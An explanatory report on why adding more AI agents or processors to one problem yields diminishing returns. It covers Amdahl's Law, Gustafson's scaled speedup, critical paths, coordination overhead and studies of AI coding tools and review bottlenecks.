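# Amdahl's Law and the Complexity Brake: Limits on Adding Compute and AI Agents to a Single Problem

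## What it means to add agents to one problem

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a goal, takes a step such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and picks the next step. It can continue for a long time without a person directing each step. Because an agent is software, anyone with enough computing power can start a second copy, or ten thousand. Dozens to thousands of agents working on one goal at the same time form a swarm. How much do the extra copies contribute? Computer designers have asked a similar question about processors since the 1960s, and managers ask it about staff.

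If one agent needs 100 hours for a task, 100 agents would need one hour if the task divides into 100 equal pieces, no piece needs the result of another, and handing out and collecting the pieces takes no time. Searching a huge archive for one name comes close to this. At the other extreme, every step needs the result of the step before, so the 99 extra agents have nothing to do and the task still takes 100 hours. Most tasks are between these extremes. If 20 of the 100 hours of work must be done in order and the other 80 divide perfectly, 100 agents need 20.8 hours, which is slightly less than five times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents still need 20.08 hours.

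The orchestrator is the agent or program that splits the work, hands out the parts and combines the results. This setup was already common in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists as examples Claude Research, a product that coordinates several instances of one model, and Claude Code, a programming tool that delegates subtasks to subagents. TechRadar's *Scaling smart* compares the orchestrator to an air traffic controller and warns that it can become a bottleneck because all traffic passes through it. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, describes the orchestrator's job formally. A task is a graph of steps, and a step becomes ready only when the agents have finished all of its prerequisites. Whenever an agent runs out of ready steps, the orchestrator starts a new agent on a ready step elsewhere in the graph. The number of agents working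 at any moment therefore can't exceed the number of ready steps, however many agents are available.

Some swarms have no orchestrator, and the agents divide the work by messaging each other. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026).

The cost of running agents is usually measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads or writes, each often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is $50 per million. If nothing went to waste, 100 agents working for one hour would use about as many tokens as one agent working for 100 hours, but in practice the totals can differ widely. In *Language Model Teams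 as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of twenty small programming jobs. When most of the jobs depended on one another and each agent had its jobs assigned in advance, the teams used on average 5.83 times the tokens of a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast.

### Three things that more agents can buy

The phrase "more agents achieve more" can mean that a team of agents finishes the same task sooner, solves a harder task, or completes more separate tasks. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

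When the goal is to finish sooner, the measure is speedup, which is the time one worker needs for a task divided by the time N workers need, or S(N) = T(1)/T(N). Efficiency, E(N), is the speedup divided by the number of workers, and it equals 1 when N workers finish N times as fast as one. If 100 agents cut the 100-hour task to 5 hours, the speedup is 20 and the efficiency is 0.2. The team uses 500 agent-hours for work that one agent does in 100, which may still be well worth it to a customer in a hurry.

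The formula doesn't apply to a task too hard for a single agent to finish, because T(1) does not exist. Performance then has to be measured in another way, such as by the share of problems solved or the quality of the best answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that a group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof 88 hours after the first ones were launched. That is a claim about solving a hard problem, and we can't calculate a speedup from it. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical about swarms, writes in an October 2026 essay that the head count shows how many AI researchers OpenAI ran, and that what the additional ones contributed has to be measured separately.

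Adding agents is easiest when the tasks are separate. If a hundred agents each take a different 100-hour task, all hundred tasks are done after 100 hours. Output is a hundred times that of one agent and efficiency in this sense is 1, although no single task finishes sooner and none is harder than one agent could manage. This can continue for as long as there are chips, money and tasks, provided the tasks really are separate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to exchange messages to complete their tasks. When the number of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini doubled from 10 to 20, the total of finished tasks rose about 1.8 times, from 102.8 to 187.0. A measure the paper calls pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4% to 46.8%, so quoting only one of the two results would be misleading.

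Most of the confusion about swarms comes from treating the easy case as evidence for the other two. A company that runs a million copies of a model for a million customers has shown that copies are easy to run in parallel, but not that a million copies would prove one theorem faster or find a proof that one copy would miss. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why the inference fails for research. Doubling every input to making goods at least doubles output, since a second factory can repeat what the first one does and a second identical car is worth as much as the first. Doubling every input to research may add much less, because the second team may repeat the first team's work, and a second identical blueprint is worth almost nothing.

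The inference does hold in some cases. A "single" task may consist of many separate ones, such as translating a thousand-page book whose chapters barely depend on each other. Or many agents may attempt the same hard problem independently when one success is enough. That works if the attempts differ and somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones, but either condition can fail.

The output of one team on one task can be measured in more than one way. Chai scores every simulated run by coverage, which is the share of steps the agents finished, and by the highest value among the finished steps. A team that mainly widens a search could score well on coverage but gain little on highest value. Such a team would be more useful to someone who wants a complete survey of a field than to someone looking for a single discovery.

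### Shapes of diminishing return

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that the gain from extra agents shrinks at some point. They disagree about how fast, and the differences become enormous as the number of agents grows. The table shows six curves, with one agent's output set to 1. The formulas were chosen to illustrate the shapes of the curves and are not fitted to data.

| Shape | Example | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Agents needed to double one agent's output |
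|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | N | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | N^0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | 4 |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | N^0.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₁₀ N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Saturating | 5N/(N + 4) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Falling after a peak | N/(1 + 0.004·N(N − 1)) | 7.4 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 3 |

In a power law, output grows as the number of agents raised to some exponent, and each doubling of output takes the same multiple of agents. Naam gives that multiple as 4 at an exponent of 0.5, 32 at 0.2 and 1,024 at 0.1. At 0.1, two doublings take more than a million times as many agents. In logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output, so each doubling takes a larger multiple of agents than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes ten times the agents and the second a hundred times. A saturating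 curve approaches a ceiling without reaching it. The table's ceiling of 5 is for the task above, with its 20 hours of ordered work, and the entry for 100 agents, 4.8, is the 100 hours divided by 20.8. In the last row, every pair of agents adds a small overhead. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so the overhead eventually outweighs the gain from adding agents. Output peaks at 16 agents, and a thousand agents produce a quarter of what one produces alone.

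Experiments have produced curves of this last kind. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an inverted U, in which performance rises up to a best team size and then declines, while token use grows with the square of the number of agents. On logic and abstract algebra, the accuracy of teams running on Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, fell by 27.45% between one agent and eight. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that average accuracy peaked at 16 agents. In one of its experiments, each agent sees only a cropped part of a hidden flag, and the group has to discuss which country it belongs to. New members bring more evidence but also more support for a wrong country. A curve can also steepen at first. In the experiments in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), efficiency per agent improved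 as the team grew, until coordination overhead offset the gains.

The shapes are hard to tell apart using data from small teams. At ten agents, the saturating and falling curves in the table are both above the square-root curve, which later overtakes them and ends up far higher. The logarithmic curve stays above the power law with exponent 0.1 until about 50 billion agents, after which the power law is higher. An experiment with five or ten agents therefore gives little evidence about how ten thousand would perform. The choice of measure can also produce a shape by itself, because a test score that cannot exceed 100% has to flatten somewhere, whatever the agents are doing.

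Adding agents usually means adding tokens, so some of the gain may come from the larger budget, and a single agent allowed to work for longer would have gained just as much from it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) held the computing budget equal across 260 configurations, so they compared ways to split a given budget. The results ranged from a gain in structured financial reasoning, with a team run by a central coordinator, to a 70% loss in step-by-step planning, with agents working independently. Adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already got more than 45% right. Their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation between results, so the 45% figure describes a tendency across these benchmarks and is too uncertain to use as a threshold for planning.

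### Four causes of loss

Two arguments mainly support the claim that extra agents add less and less. The older one, now known as Amdahl's Law, comes from Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM. Some steps of a task have to run in order, and additional workers shorten only the rest. However many workers are added, the task can't take less time than those ordered steps.

The other argument is the complexity brake, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves put forward in a 2011 article about forecasts of superhuman AI. They argued that progress in understanding a complex system such as the brain slows down because each advance reveals more to understand. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, says that each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one.

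Amdahl's Law and the complexity brake are easy to confuse because both lead to diminishing returns. Amdahl's Law concerns how the steps of a fixed task depend on each other. Its limit follows from which steps must wait for others, even if every step is equally easy. The complexity brake concerns how difficulty grows as the work advances. It would slow a single scientist working alone for forty years, a case to which Amdahl's Law doesn't apply. A studio rendering 100,000 equally difficult film frames faces no complexity brake, but it can't assemble the film until the last frame is done.

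Coordination also uses up time and tokens, as agents divide work, exchange messages, wait for one another and repair conflicts. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a trial in which 50 agents had three hours to build a colony in a video game. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. Agents can also duplicate each other's work, and copies of one model are especially prone to this. Trammell notes that their biases are highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

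None of these four causes implies any of the others. A hundred agents that never communicate have no coordination overhead, but may all give the same wrong answer. Calculations that each need the previous result must be done in order, even if one agent does them all without duplicating anything. Mieczkowski and colleagues come close to isolating coordination overhead. They ran the same kinds of programming tasks with jobs assigned in advance and with agents choosing their own. The order of the steps and the limit from Amdahl's Law were the same in both cases, but the median speedup was 1.36 with assigned jobs and 0.88 with self-chosen ones. The self-organising teams were typically slower than one agent because members overwrote each other's files, started jobs too early, or spent rounds talking without finishing anything.

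The distinction matters because the losses need different remedies, and a remedy for one can add to another. For example, messages help agents avoid repeating each other's work, but they take time and tokens. Better models may get better at teamwork. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected that people would need to design organisations for agents, but in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he concludes that AI can learn to organise work too. If he is right, agents will spend less time and fewer tokens on coordination, and perhaps duplicate less work. They would still have to follow the same order of steps until someone found another way to do the task, and better teamwork would not make the next discovery easier.

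Few experiments so far have separated the causes. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents one well-defined research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed period. This would show the size at which additional agents mostly repeat or interfere with others' work. The complexity brake would still have some effect on the result, because a larger population gets further in the same period and so reaches harder steps. Measuring how long each population takes to reach the same improvement would reduce that effect.

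## Amdahl's Law: the limit set by steps that must be done in order

Gene Amdahl made his argument in April 1967 at a computing conference in Atlantic City. The organisers billed his session as a debate on the best approach to large computing capability, according to the programme in dblp's *AFIPS Spring Joint Computing Conference 1967*. The other speakers included Daniel Slotnick, whose ILLIAC IV was to have up to 256 processors that would all carry out the same instruction at once on different data. Amdahl, who had designed IBM's System/360, defended the single fast processor.

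Amdahl started from a measurement that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on "data management housekeeping", a share that had hardly changed in ten years. He thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve this share, but that nobody was likely to cut it to a third of its size. The housekeeping also seemed to be sequential, so more processors would not shorten it. He concluded that parallel machines could run at most five to seven times as fast as sequential ones. If housekeeping takes 20% of the original time and everything else takes no time, the job runs five times as fast. If housekeeping takes a third of 40%, or about 13%, the job runs 7.5 times as fast.

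The paper also made two arguments that are not part of what people now call Amdahl's Law. One was that physical problems are irregular, with uneven boundaries and effects that spread at different speeds. Amdahl estimated that this would cut a parallel machine's performance to between a third and a tenth of its performance on a simplified version of the problem. The other was about price. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance, while a single larger machine with twice the hardware would, judging by past data, deliver four times the performance. The price argument has held up poorly since the mid-2000s, when chip makers found it increasingly hard to speed up single processors and began putting several on each chip.

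The printed paper has no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint remark, but the talk apparently included one. In the abstract of *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, Amdahl (2013) promises to clarify the performance formula he originally presented. HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015) reports that he showed the formula on slides, and that Willis Ware repeated it three years later in a RAND Corporation report, calling it "Amdahl's law". Contrary to common belief, the tribute says, Amdahl wasn't opposed to parallel computing and never meant his argument to cover machines with separate memories whose processors each follow their own instructions. A swarm of agents resembles those machines more than it resembles the ILLIAC IV, but the algebra is the same for any kind of worker.

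### From a share of the work to a ceiling on speed

Take the time one worker needs for the whole task as 1. The serial fraction, s, is the share of that time that goes on steps which must run in order and which nobody can divide. The rest of the work is 1 − s. With N workers, the serial steps still take s, since only one worker at a time can do anything about them. The other work takes (1 − s)/N if it divides evenly. Adding the two gives the total time:

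T(N) = s + (1 − s)/N

Dividing the one-worker time, 1, by T(N) gives the speedup:

S(N) = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. HPCwire reports that Amdahl expected the ILLIAC IV's operating system to take 25 to 45% of the machine's cycles, and that he predicted a speedup of two to four times on 64 processors. The formula matches his estimate, giving a speedup of 3.8 for s = 0.25 and 2.2 for s = 0.45.

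The next table applies the formula to a task that takes one worker 100 hours, of which 10 are serial, so s = 0.1.

| Workers | Hours needed | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10.009 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Most of the gain comes early. Nine workers are five times as fast as one, half the ceiling of ten. In general, reaching half the ceiling takes (1 − s)/s workers. Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves 49 minutes, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves another five.

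Even a very small serial fraction matters for a large team. With 1,024 workers, a serial fraction of 1% limits the speedup to 91, and 4% limits it to 24. With 10,000 workers, a serial fraction of 0.01%, or 36 seconds of a 100-hour task, halves the speedup from 10,000 to about 5,000.

### What the waste costs

If efficiency is the useful share of a team's time, then 1 − E(N) is the wasted share. The 100 workers in the table are on the job for 10.9 hours, or 1,090 worker-hours, but the task contains only 100 hours of work. 99 workers spend the other 990 worker-hours, 91% of the total, waiting through ten hours of serial steps.

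In 1967 this idle time wasted money, because an idle processor had cost as much to buy as a busy one. An AI agent, however, uses no tokens while it waits. If the orchestrator runs agents only when steps are ready for them, the token bill for 100 agents could in principle stay close to that of one. The customer would then get the result nine times sooner without paying for the 91% of agent time spent idle.

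In practice, waiting agents may still cost money, because they can go on producing tokens by checking for messages, rereading shared files or doing work nobody needs. Suppose an agent produces 100,000 output tokens an hour. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, the 100 useful hours cost $500. If the 99 waiting agents kept producing tokens at the same rate, they would add $4,950. Reserved hardware also costs money whether or not agents are running on it. A company that owns its chips can give the spare ones to other customers' agents, but only when there is demand.

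A team with no idle workers can still have an efficiency below 1. Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, point out that N processors can all be fully busy and still be less than N times as fast as one, because the parallel version of a program often contains more operations. For example, it may be quicker for every processor to calculate a number they all need than for one to calculate it and send it to the others. Similarly, agents can finish sooner by each looking up the same fact instead of waiting for one to share it, but every lookup uses tokens. Efficiency as defined here therefore measures how much an extra agent adds to speed, and working out how much it adds to the cost requires counting tokens.

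### Total work and the critical path

The formula treats all work as either strictly ordered or perfectly divisible. *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (Los Alamos Science, 1983) states the underlying assumption that, at any instant, either all the processors are operating or only one is. Most real tasks instead consist of steps of different lengths, some of which can run side by side.

A more exact version of the law uses two quantities. The total work, W, is the time of all the steps added together, which is also the time one worker needs. The critical path, C, is the longest chain of steps each of which must wait for the one before. Then:

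T(N) ≥ the larger of W/N and C

N workers can do at most N hours of work in an hour, so the speedup can't exceed N. It also can't exceed W/C, because nobody can start a step before its prerequisites are finished.

As an example, take a study of whether air pollution worsens asthma in a city:

| Step | Hours | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Settle the question and the method | 5 | – |
| B. Collect and clean the data | 30 | A |
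| C. Write and test the analysis program | 20 | A |
| D. Review earlier studies | 25 | A |
| E. Run the analysis | 10 | B, C |
| F. Write the report | 10 | D, E |

The total work is 100 hours. The longest chain, A–B–E–F, takes 55 hours, so no team can be more than about 1.8 times as fast as one worker (100/55). Three workers reach this limit by doing B, C and D at the same time, and a fourth would have nothing to do. Two workers need 60 hours, because whoever writes the analysis program has to review the earlier studies afterwards, and the report has to wait for that review.

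Amdahl's formula with s = 0.55, the critical path's share of the work, gives 70 hours for three workers instead of 55. This is too high because the formula leaves out any work done alongside the critical path. By a standard result in scheduling theory, the time can't exceed C + (W − C)/N as long as no worker stands idle while a step is ready. This is Amdahl's formula with s = C/W, so 70 hours is the worst case. The real time lies between this upper bound and the lower bound, and the two bounds converge as the number of workers grows.

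The example also shows why removing a bottleneck can save less time than expected. Suppose the data come from three sources, and three agents can collect them separately in 10 hours each. Step B now takes 10 hours instead of 30. If the whole study also got 20 hours shorter, it would take 35 hours, but it takes 45 because the longest chain is now A–C–E–F and writing the program has become the bottleneck.

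### What the formula takes for granted

Amdahl's formula assumes that the task and the method are fixed, that all workers are equal, and that somebody knows how the work divides.

Copies of one model may work at different speeds, as processors of the same design can. Gustafson and colleagues found that some processors ran slower because hardware defects triggered error correction. The time for an addition also depended on the numbers. Adding 3.14 and 0.0003 took longer than adding 3.14 and 3.15. When every worker has a piece of the task and the next step needs all the pieces, that step must wait for the slowest worker. Mieczkowski and colleagues report such stragglers in teams of agents as well.

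The speedup can also exceed 1/s if one member of the team is faster at the serial steps than the single worker used for comparison. Memory can have a similar effect. N processors are sometimes more than N times as fast as one because the problem fits into their combined fast memory but not into a single machine's. Agents have a comparable limit because a language model can take in only a certain amount of text at once. A team can divide material that is too long for one agent to take in at once, and the single agent's time is then a poor baseline.

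Whether anyone knows the division depends on the task. A programmer can time each part of an existing program and calculate s. For work that nobody has done before, s is a guess. It is possible to work backwards from an observed speedup by rearranging the formula:

s = (1/S − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N)

If ten agents finish four times as fast as one, then s = 0.17. That figure includes the steps that had to run in order and everything else that slowed the team down, such as messages and unevenly sized pieces of work. Comparing several team sizes helps separate these causes, because ordered steps alone would give roughly the same s every time. An s that rises with team size suggests that coordination is taking up a growing share of the time.

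This is one reason to be careful with versions of the law written for agents. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, propose an "Agent Speedup" formula modelled on Amdahl's. They call it a back-of-envelope heuristic rather than a validated law, and say the main open task is to test its predictions.

Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed method, so its estimate of speedup can be too high or too low when the method changes. Los Alamos Science calls the formula inadequate because a parallel machine seldom runs the same instructions as a single processor. It needs extra ones to synchronize the processors and pass data between them. The article adds a term for this overhead, which usually grows with the number of processors. With this term, speedup reaches a maximum and then falls as processors are added, so leaving out the overhead makes Amdahl's formula too optimistic.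 The formula is too pessimistic if the team can switch to a method with fewer steps that must be done in order.

### Gustafson's reply

The best-known objection to Amdahl's Law is that it assumes a fixed task. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs the same problem on different numbers of processors. When people get a bigger machine, they use it to solve a bigger problem in the time they are willing to wait, for instance by simulating an object on a finer grid. The work that can be split among processors then grows with the number of processors, while the serial part, which includes loading the program and reading input, stays about the same.

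His formula starts from the parallel run. Let that run last 1 unit of time, and let s′ be the share of it that goes on serial steps. During the remaining 1 − s′, all N processors are working. A single processor would need s′ for the serial steps and N(1 − s′) for the rest. The ratio of the two times is:

Scaled speedup = s′ + N(1 − s′)

Gustafson credits this formula to E. Barsis, a colleague at Sandia National Laboratories. The speedup it gives rises linearly with the number of workers and has no upper limit. Suppose 100 workers spend one hour of a ten-hour run on serial steps and the other nine hours working in parallel. They do 1 + 900 = 901 hours of work in ten hours, a scaled speedup of 90.1. For a fixed task with s = 0.1, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 9.2 with the same 100 workers.

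Gustafson supported the argument with results from a machine with 1,024 processors. He and his colleagues reported speedups of 1,021 for a calculation of stress in a beam, 1,020 for a simulation of waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow. The work won a prize for parallel processing and $100 from Alan Karp, who had challenged the field to show a speedup of 200 on a real scientific problem. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA technical report, stories in national newspapers and the magazine *Science* suggested that the result had disproved Amdahl's Law.

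Gustafson, Montry and Benner ran three applications on 1,024 processors. When they let the problem grow with the machine, the speedups were 1,009 to 1,020 (the figures differ slightly between the two papers). When they kept the problem the same size, the 1,024 processors were 502 to 637 times as fast as one. These fixed-size speedups fit Amdahl's formula, with serial fractions of 0.06 to 0.1%.

Some of the confusion came from the two meanings of "serial fraction". Gustafson gives serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8% for his programs, and Amdahl's formula would turn these into speedups of only about 110 to 200. But *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson's figure is a share of the parallel run's time, while Amdahl's is a share of the time one processor would take to do everything. If 0.4% of a run on 1,024 processors is serial, the same steps would make up about four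 millionths of the time one processor needs for the enlarged problem. With s = 0.000004, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1,020, the same as Gustafson's. The two laws use the same arithmetic and differ in which task they measure.

In the scaled case, the one-processor time was partly hypothetical. The largest wave simulation used a grid of 6,144 by 6,144 points and needed 340 megabytes of memory, but each processor had half a megabyte, so none could have run it alone. The researchers instead measured how much time the 1,024 processors lost to waiting and communication, and calculated the speedup from that. In their worked example, the loss is 40 seconds out of 10,000.

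Scaled speedup is the right measure for someone who needs the best possible answer by a given time. A weather service with more processors will use them for a more detailed forecast, because a forecast that takes an hour is fast enough. Likewise, if a company gives agents one night to survey a market, a hundred can cover far more of it than one could. But scaled speedup does not measure how much sooner a fixed task will be finished. For that, the relevant Sandia results are the speedups of 502 to 637.

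Even for growing tasks, the formula depends on the serial part staying small. That was a reasonable approximation for Gustafson's simulations, in which loading the program took about as long for a large grid as for a small one. This assumption is less safe for agents, because someone has to read and combine what they find. If a hundred times as much material takes a hundred times as long to combine, and one agent does the combining, the scaled formula turns back into Amdahl's and the speedup in the example above falls from 90.1 to 9.2. Splitting up the combining would help, but that means changing the method.

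### Shorter paths and faster steps

Sometimes steps must be done in order only because of the method chosen, and a different method has a much shorter critical path. Adding up 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions, each of which needs the previous total, so extra workers don't help. But we can also add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on. This still takes 1,023 additions, but with enough workers they can be done in ten rounds. Other calculations seem to have to be done in order. If each step scrambles the output of the one before, as when a computer applies a cryptographic hash function to its own result a million times, nobody knows a general shortcut.

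Finding a better method can take research. In 1983 Los Alamos Science described it as far from evident that the methods then used on single processors contained enough parallelism, and called for work on replacements. Five years later Gustafson and colleagues at Sandia reported that they had reduced the serial fraction to 0.1% or less for fixed problems, compared with the several percent that people often attributed to scientific programs. They did this by overlapping communication with calculation, spreading the load more evenly and removing dependencies between operations. A serial fraction of 3% limits speedup to a factor of 33, while 0.1% allows up to 1,000.

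Sometimes a team can shorten the path by doing work it may have to throw away. A mathematician who needs a lemma (an intermediate result) for a theorem would normally prove the lemma first. With more agents, some can try to prove the lemma while others assume it is true and work on the rest of the proof. If both succeed, the time is that of the longer part, plus whatever it takes to put them together. If the lemma turns out to be false, the second group may have wasted its effort. This is where cheap copies are an advantage, although the agents doing work that may prove useless do use tokens. (Starting many independent attempts at the whole problem is a different strategy.)

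The remaining option is to speed up the serial steps, which is close to what Amdahl recommended. He wrote that effort spent on parallel processing "is wasted" unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. In the earlier example of a 100-hour task with ten serial hours, 100 agents finish in 10.9 hours. Doubling the number of agents reduces this to 10.45 hours, while keeping 100 agents and doubling the speed of the serial steps reduces it to 5.9 hours. Saylor Academy gives a similar example of a program with two parts, one of which takes up more of the running time. Making that part twice as fast speeds up the whole program by 1.60 times, while making the other part five times as fast, which presumably takes more effort, speeds it up by only 1.25 times.

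Chips that generate tokens faster, quicker tools, or a stronger model that needs fewer steps to reach the same result could shorten the time agents spend on serial steps. People may also be able to reduce the serial share. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, treats human judgment as the serial part and argues that teams can shrink it by turning repeated decisions into tests and written specifications.

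Speedup as defined here can hide such improvements. If every agent becomes twice as fast at everything, 100 agents finish in 5.45 hours instead of 10.9, but one agent finishes in 50 hours instead of 100, so the speedup is still 9.2. A low ceiling on speedup therefore limits the gain from adding agents but does not determine how fast better agents could solve the problem.

### One hard problem, solved sooner

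Someone who sets a swarm to work on an unsolved problem usually wants one answer sooner, so the task is fixed, as Amdahl's Law assumes. Gustafson's reply mostly doesn't apply here, because a more general theorem might be welcome but doesn't replace the one that was asked for. The reply does apply to parts of the work, such as searching the literature or checking a very large number of cases. Amdahl's premise of equal workers is also roughly right for copies of one model, apart from stragglers.

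The other two premises fail. Nobody knows at the start which method will succeed, so the problem has no single serial fraction. Each route to a solution has its own critical path and its own bound, and the agents may find a shorter route than the one people expected. Nobody knows how the work divides until it is done, either, and even then it is hard to decide how many failed attempts to count as part of it.

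So the formula can't forecast how much 10,000 agents would add on an open problem, but it can show what a forecast assumes about the ordered steps. For 10,000 agents to be 5,000 times as fast as one, ordered steps must make up no more than about 0.01% of the work. If the order of the steps alone keeps any number of agents from being more than ten times as fast, those steps must make up at least 10%. Both claims need evidence about the steps themselves, and the elapsed time of a successful run provides only a little. The 88 hours that OpenAI reported for its Navier–Stokes proof imply only that the critical path of the method its agents used was at most 88 hours long at the speed they worked.

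## Steps that more agents do not speed up

The serial fraction of a task depends on where the task is defined to begin and end. Writing the code for a new software feature may divide well among agents, but getting the feature to customers also requires a specification, code review, testing and someone's decision to release it. Adding more agents to write code doesn't shorten any of those steps.

Suppose a feature takes 50 working days, with 8 for the specification, 15 for coding, 7 for review, 10 for testing and 10 for release approval. Each step starts only after the previous one ends. Agents take over the coding and finish it ten times faster, in a day and a half, while the other steps take as long as before.

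| What counts as the task | Days before | Days after | Speedup | Ceiling if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 15 | 1.5 | 10 | none |
| Code and review | 22 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Code, review and testing | 32 | 18.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| The whole feature | 50 | 36.5 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

Coding takes 30% of the 50 days, so Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1/(0.7 + 0.3/10), or 1.37, for the whole feature. If coding took no time, the other steps would still take 35 days, and the speedup would be 50/35, or 1.43. All four rows describe the same agents doing the same work, so a programmer who reports a tenfold speedup in coding and a manager who reports a 37% gain for the whole feature can both be right.

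The steps that make up the 35 days are hard to speed up for different reasons. Nobody can review a change before someone has written it, but different people can review different changes at the same time, so with many changes the limit is the number of reviewers. If agents write 100 changes a day and reviewers get through 30, more agents only lengthen the queue, while more reviewers would shorten it. If a payroll program had to run through one month-end before its release, neither more agents nor more reviewers would shorten the wait. Amdahl's formula treats both cases alike, since adding agents speeds up neither, even though a company can speed up review by hiring.

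### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of how gains in coding carry through to finished software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own.

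With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes), the 180% increase that the press usually quotes. Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project's main code) rose 2.5 times. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases by 30%.

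To explain this pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with one stage shows what this means. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into turning it into a product, both equal to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight:

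Output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent −3 (1 − 1/0.25). Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's formula has the same form but an exponent of −1, which means an elasticity of 0.5. With equal shares, output could at most double. This limit is higher because the formula assumes that time saved on one step can go to the others. If the reviewers were a separate group who were already fully busy, extra code would add nothing and the elasticity would be zero. The estimate of 0.25 lies between this case and Amdahl's.

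The study counts output per developer and doesn't time any fixed task, so the 30% is not a measured ceiling and doesn't directly give a serial fraction. Lines of code are also a poor unit, because AI tools may write longer programs. Developers may release on a fixed schedule and put more into each release, which would make the gain look smaller than it was, but the extra releases may also be worth less than the earlier ones. In four app marketplaces, the study found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the new apps are poor or users take time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

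The losses are easier to trace inside a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. Part of that increase would have happened anyway or had other causes. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same months whose use of AI had not changed.

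The share of pull requests that the firm merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which the study calls essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the firm wasn't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. These figures don't prove that quality held up, because lenient reviewing can keep the merge rate high, and code that nobody undoes can still be hard to maintain.

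The number of pull requests across the firm grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The firm handled the rest through silent approvals and AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Given the growth in volume, these shares suggest that pull requests with some human review grew about 2.4-fold and those with a human comment about 1.7-fold. The latter is close to the growth in human reviewers, as one would expect if careful human review depends on their number.

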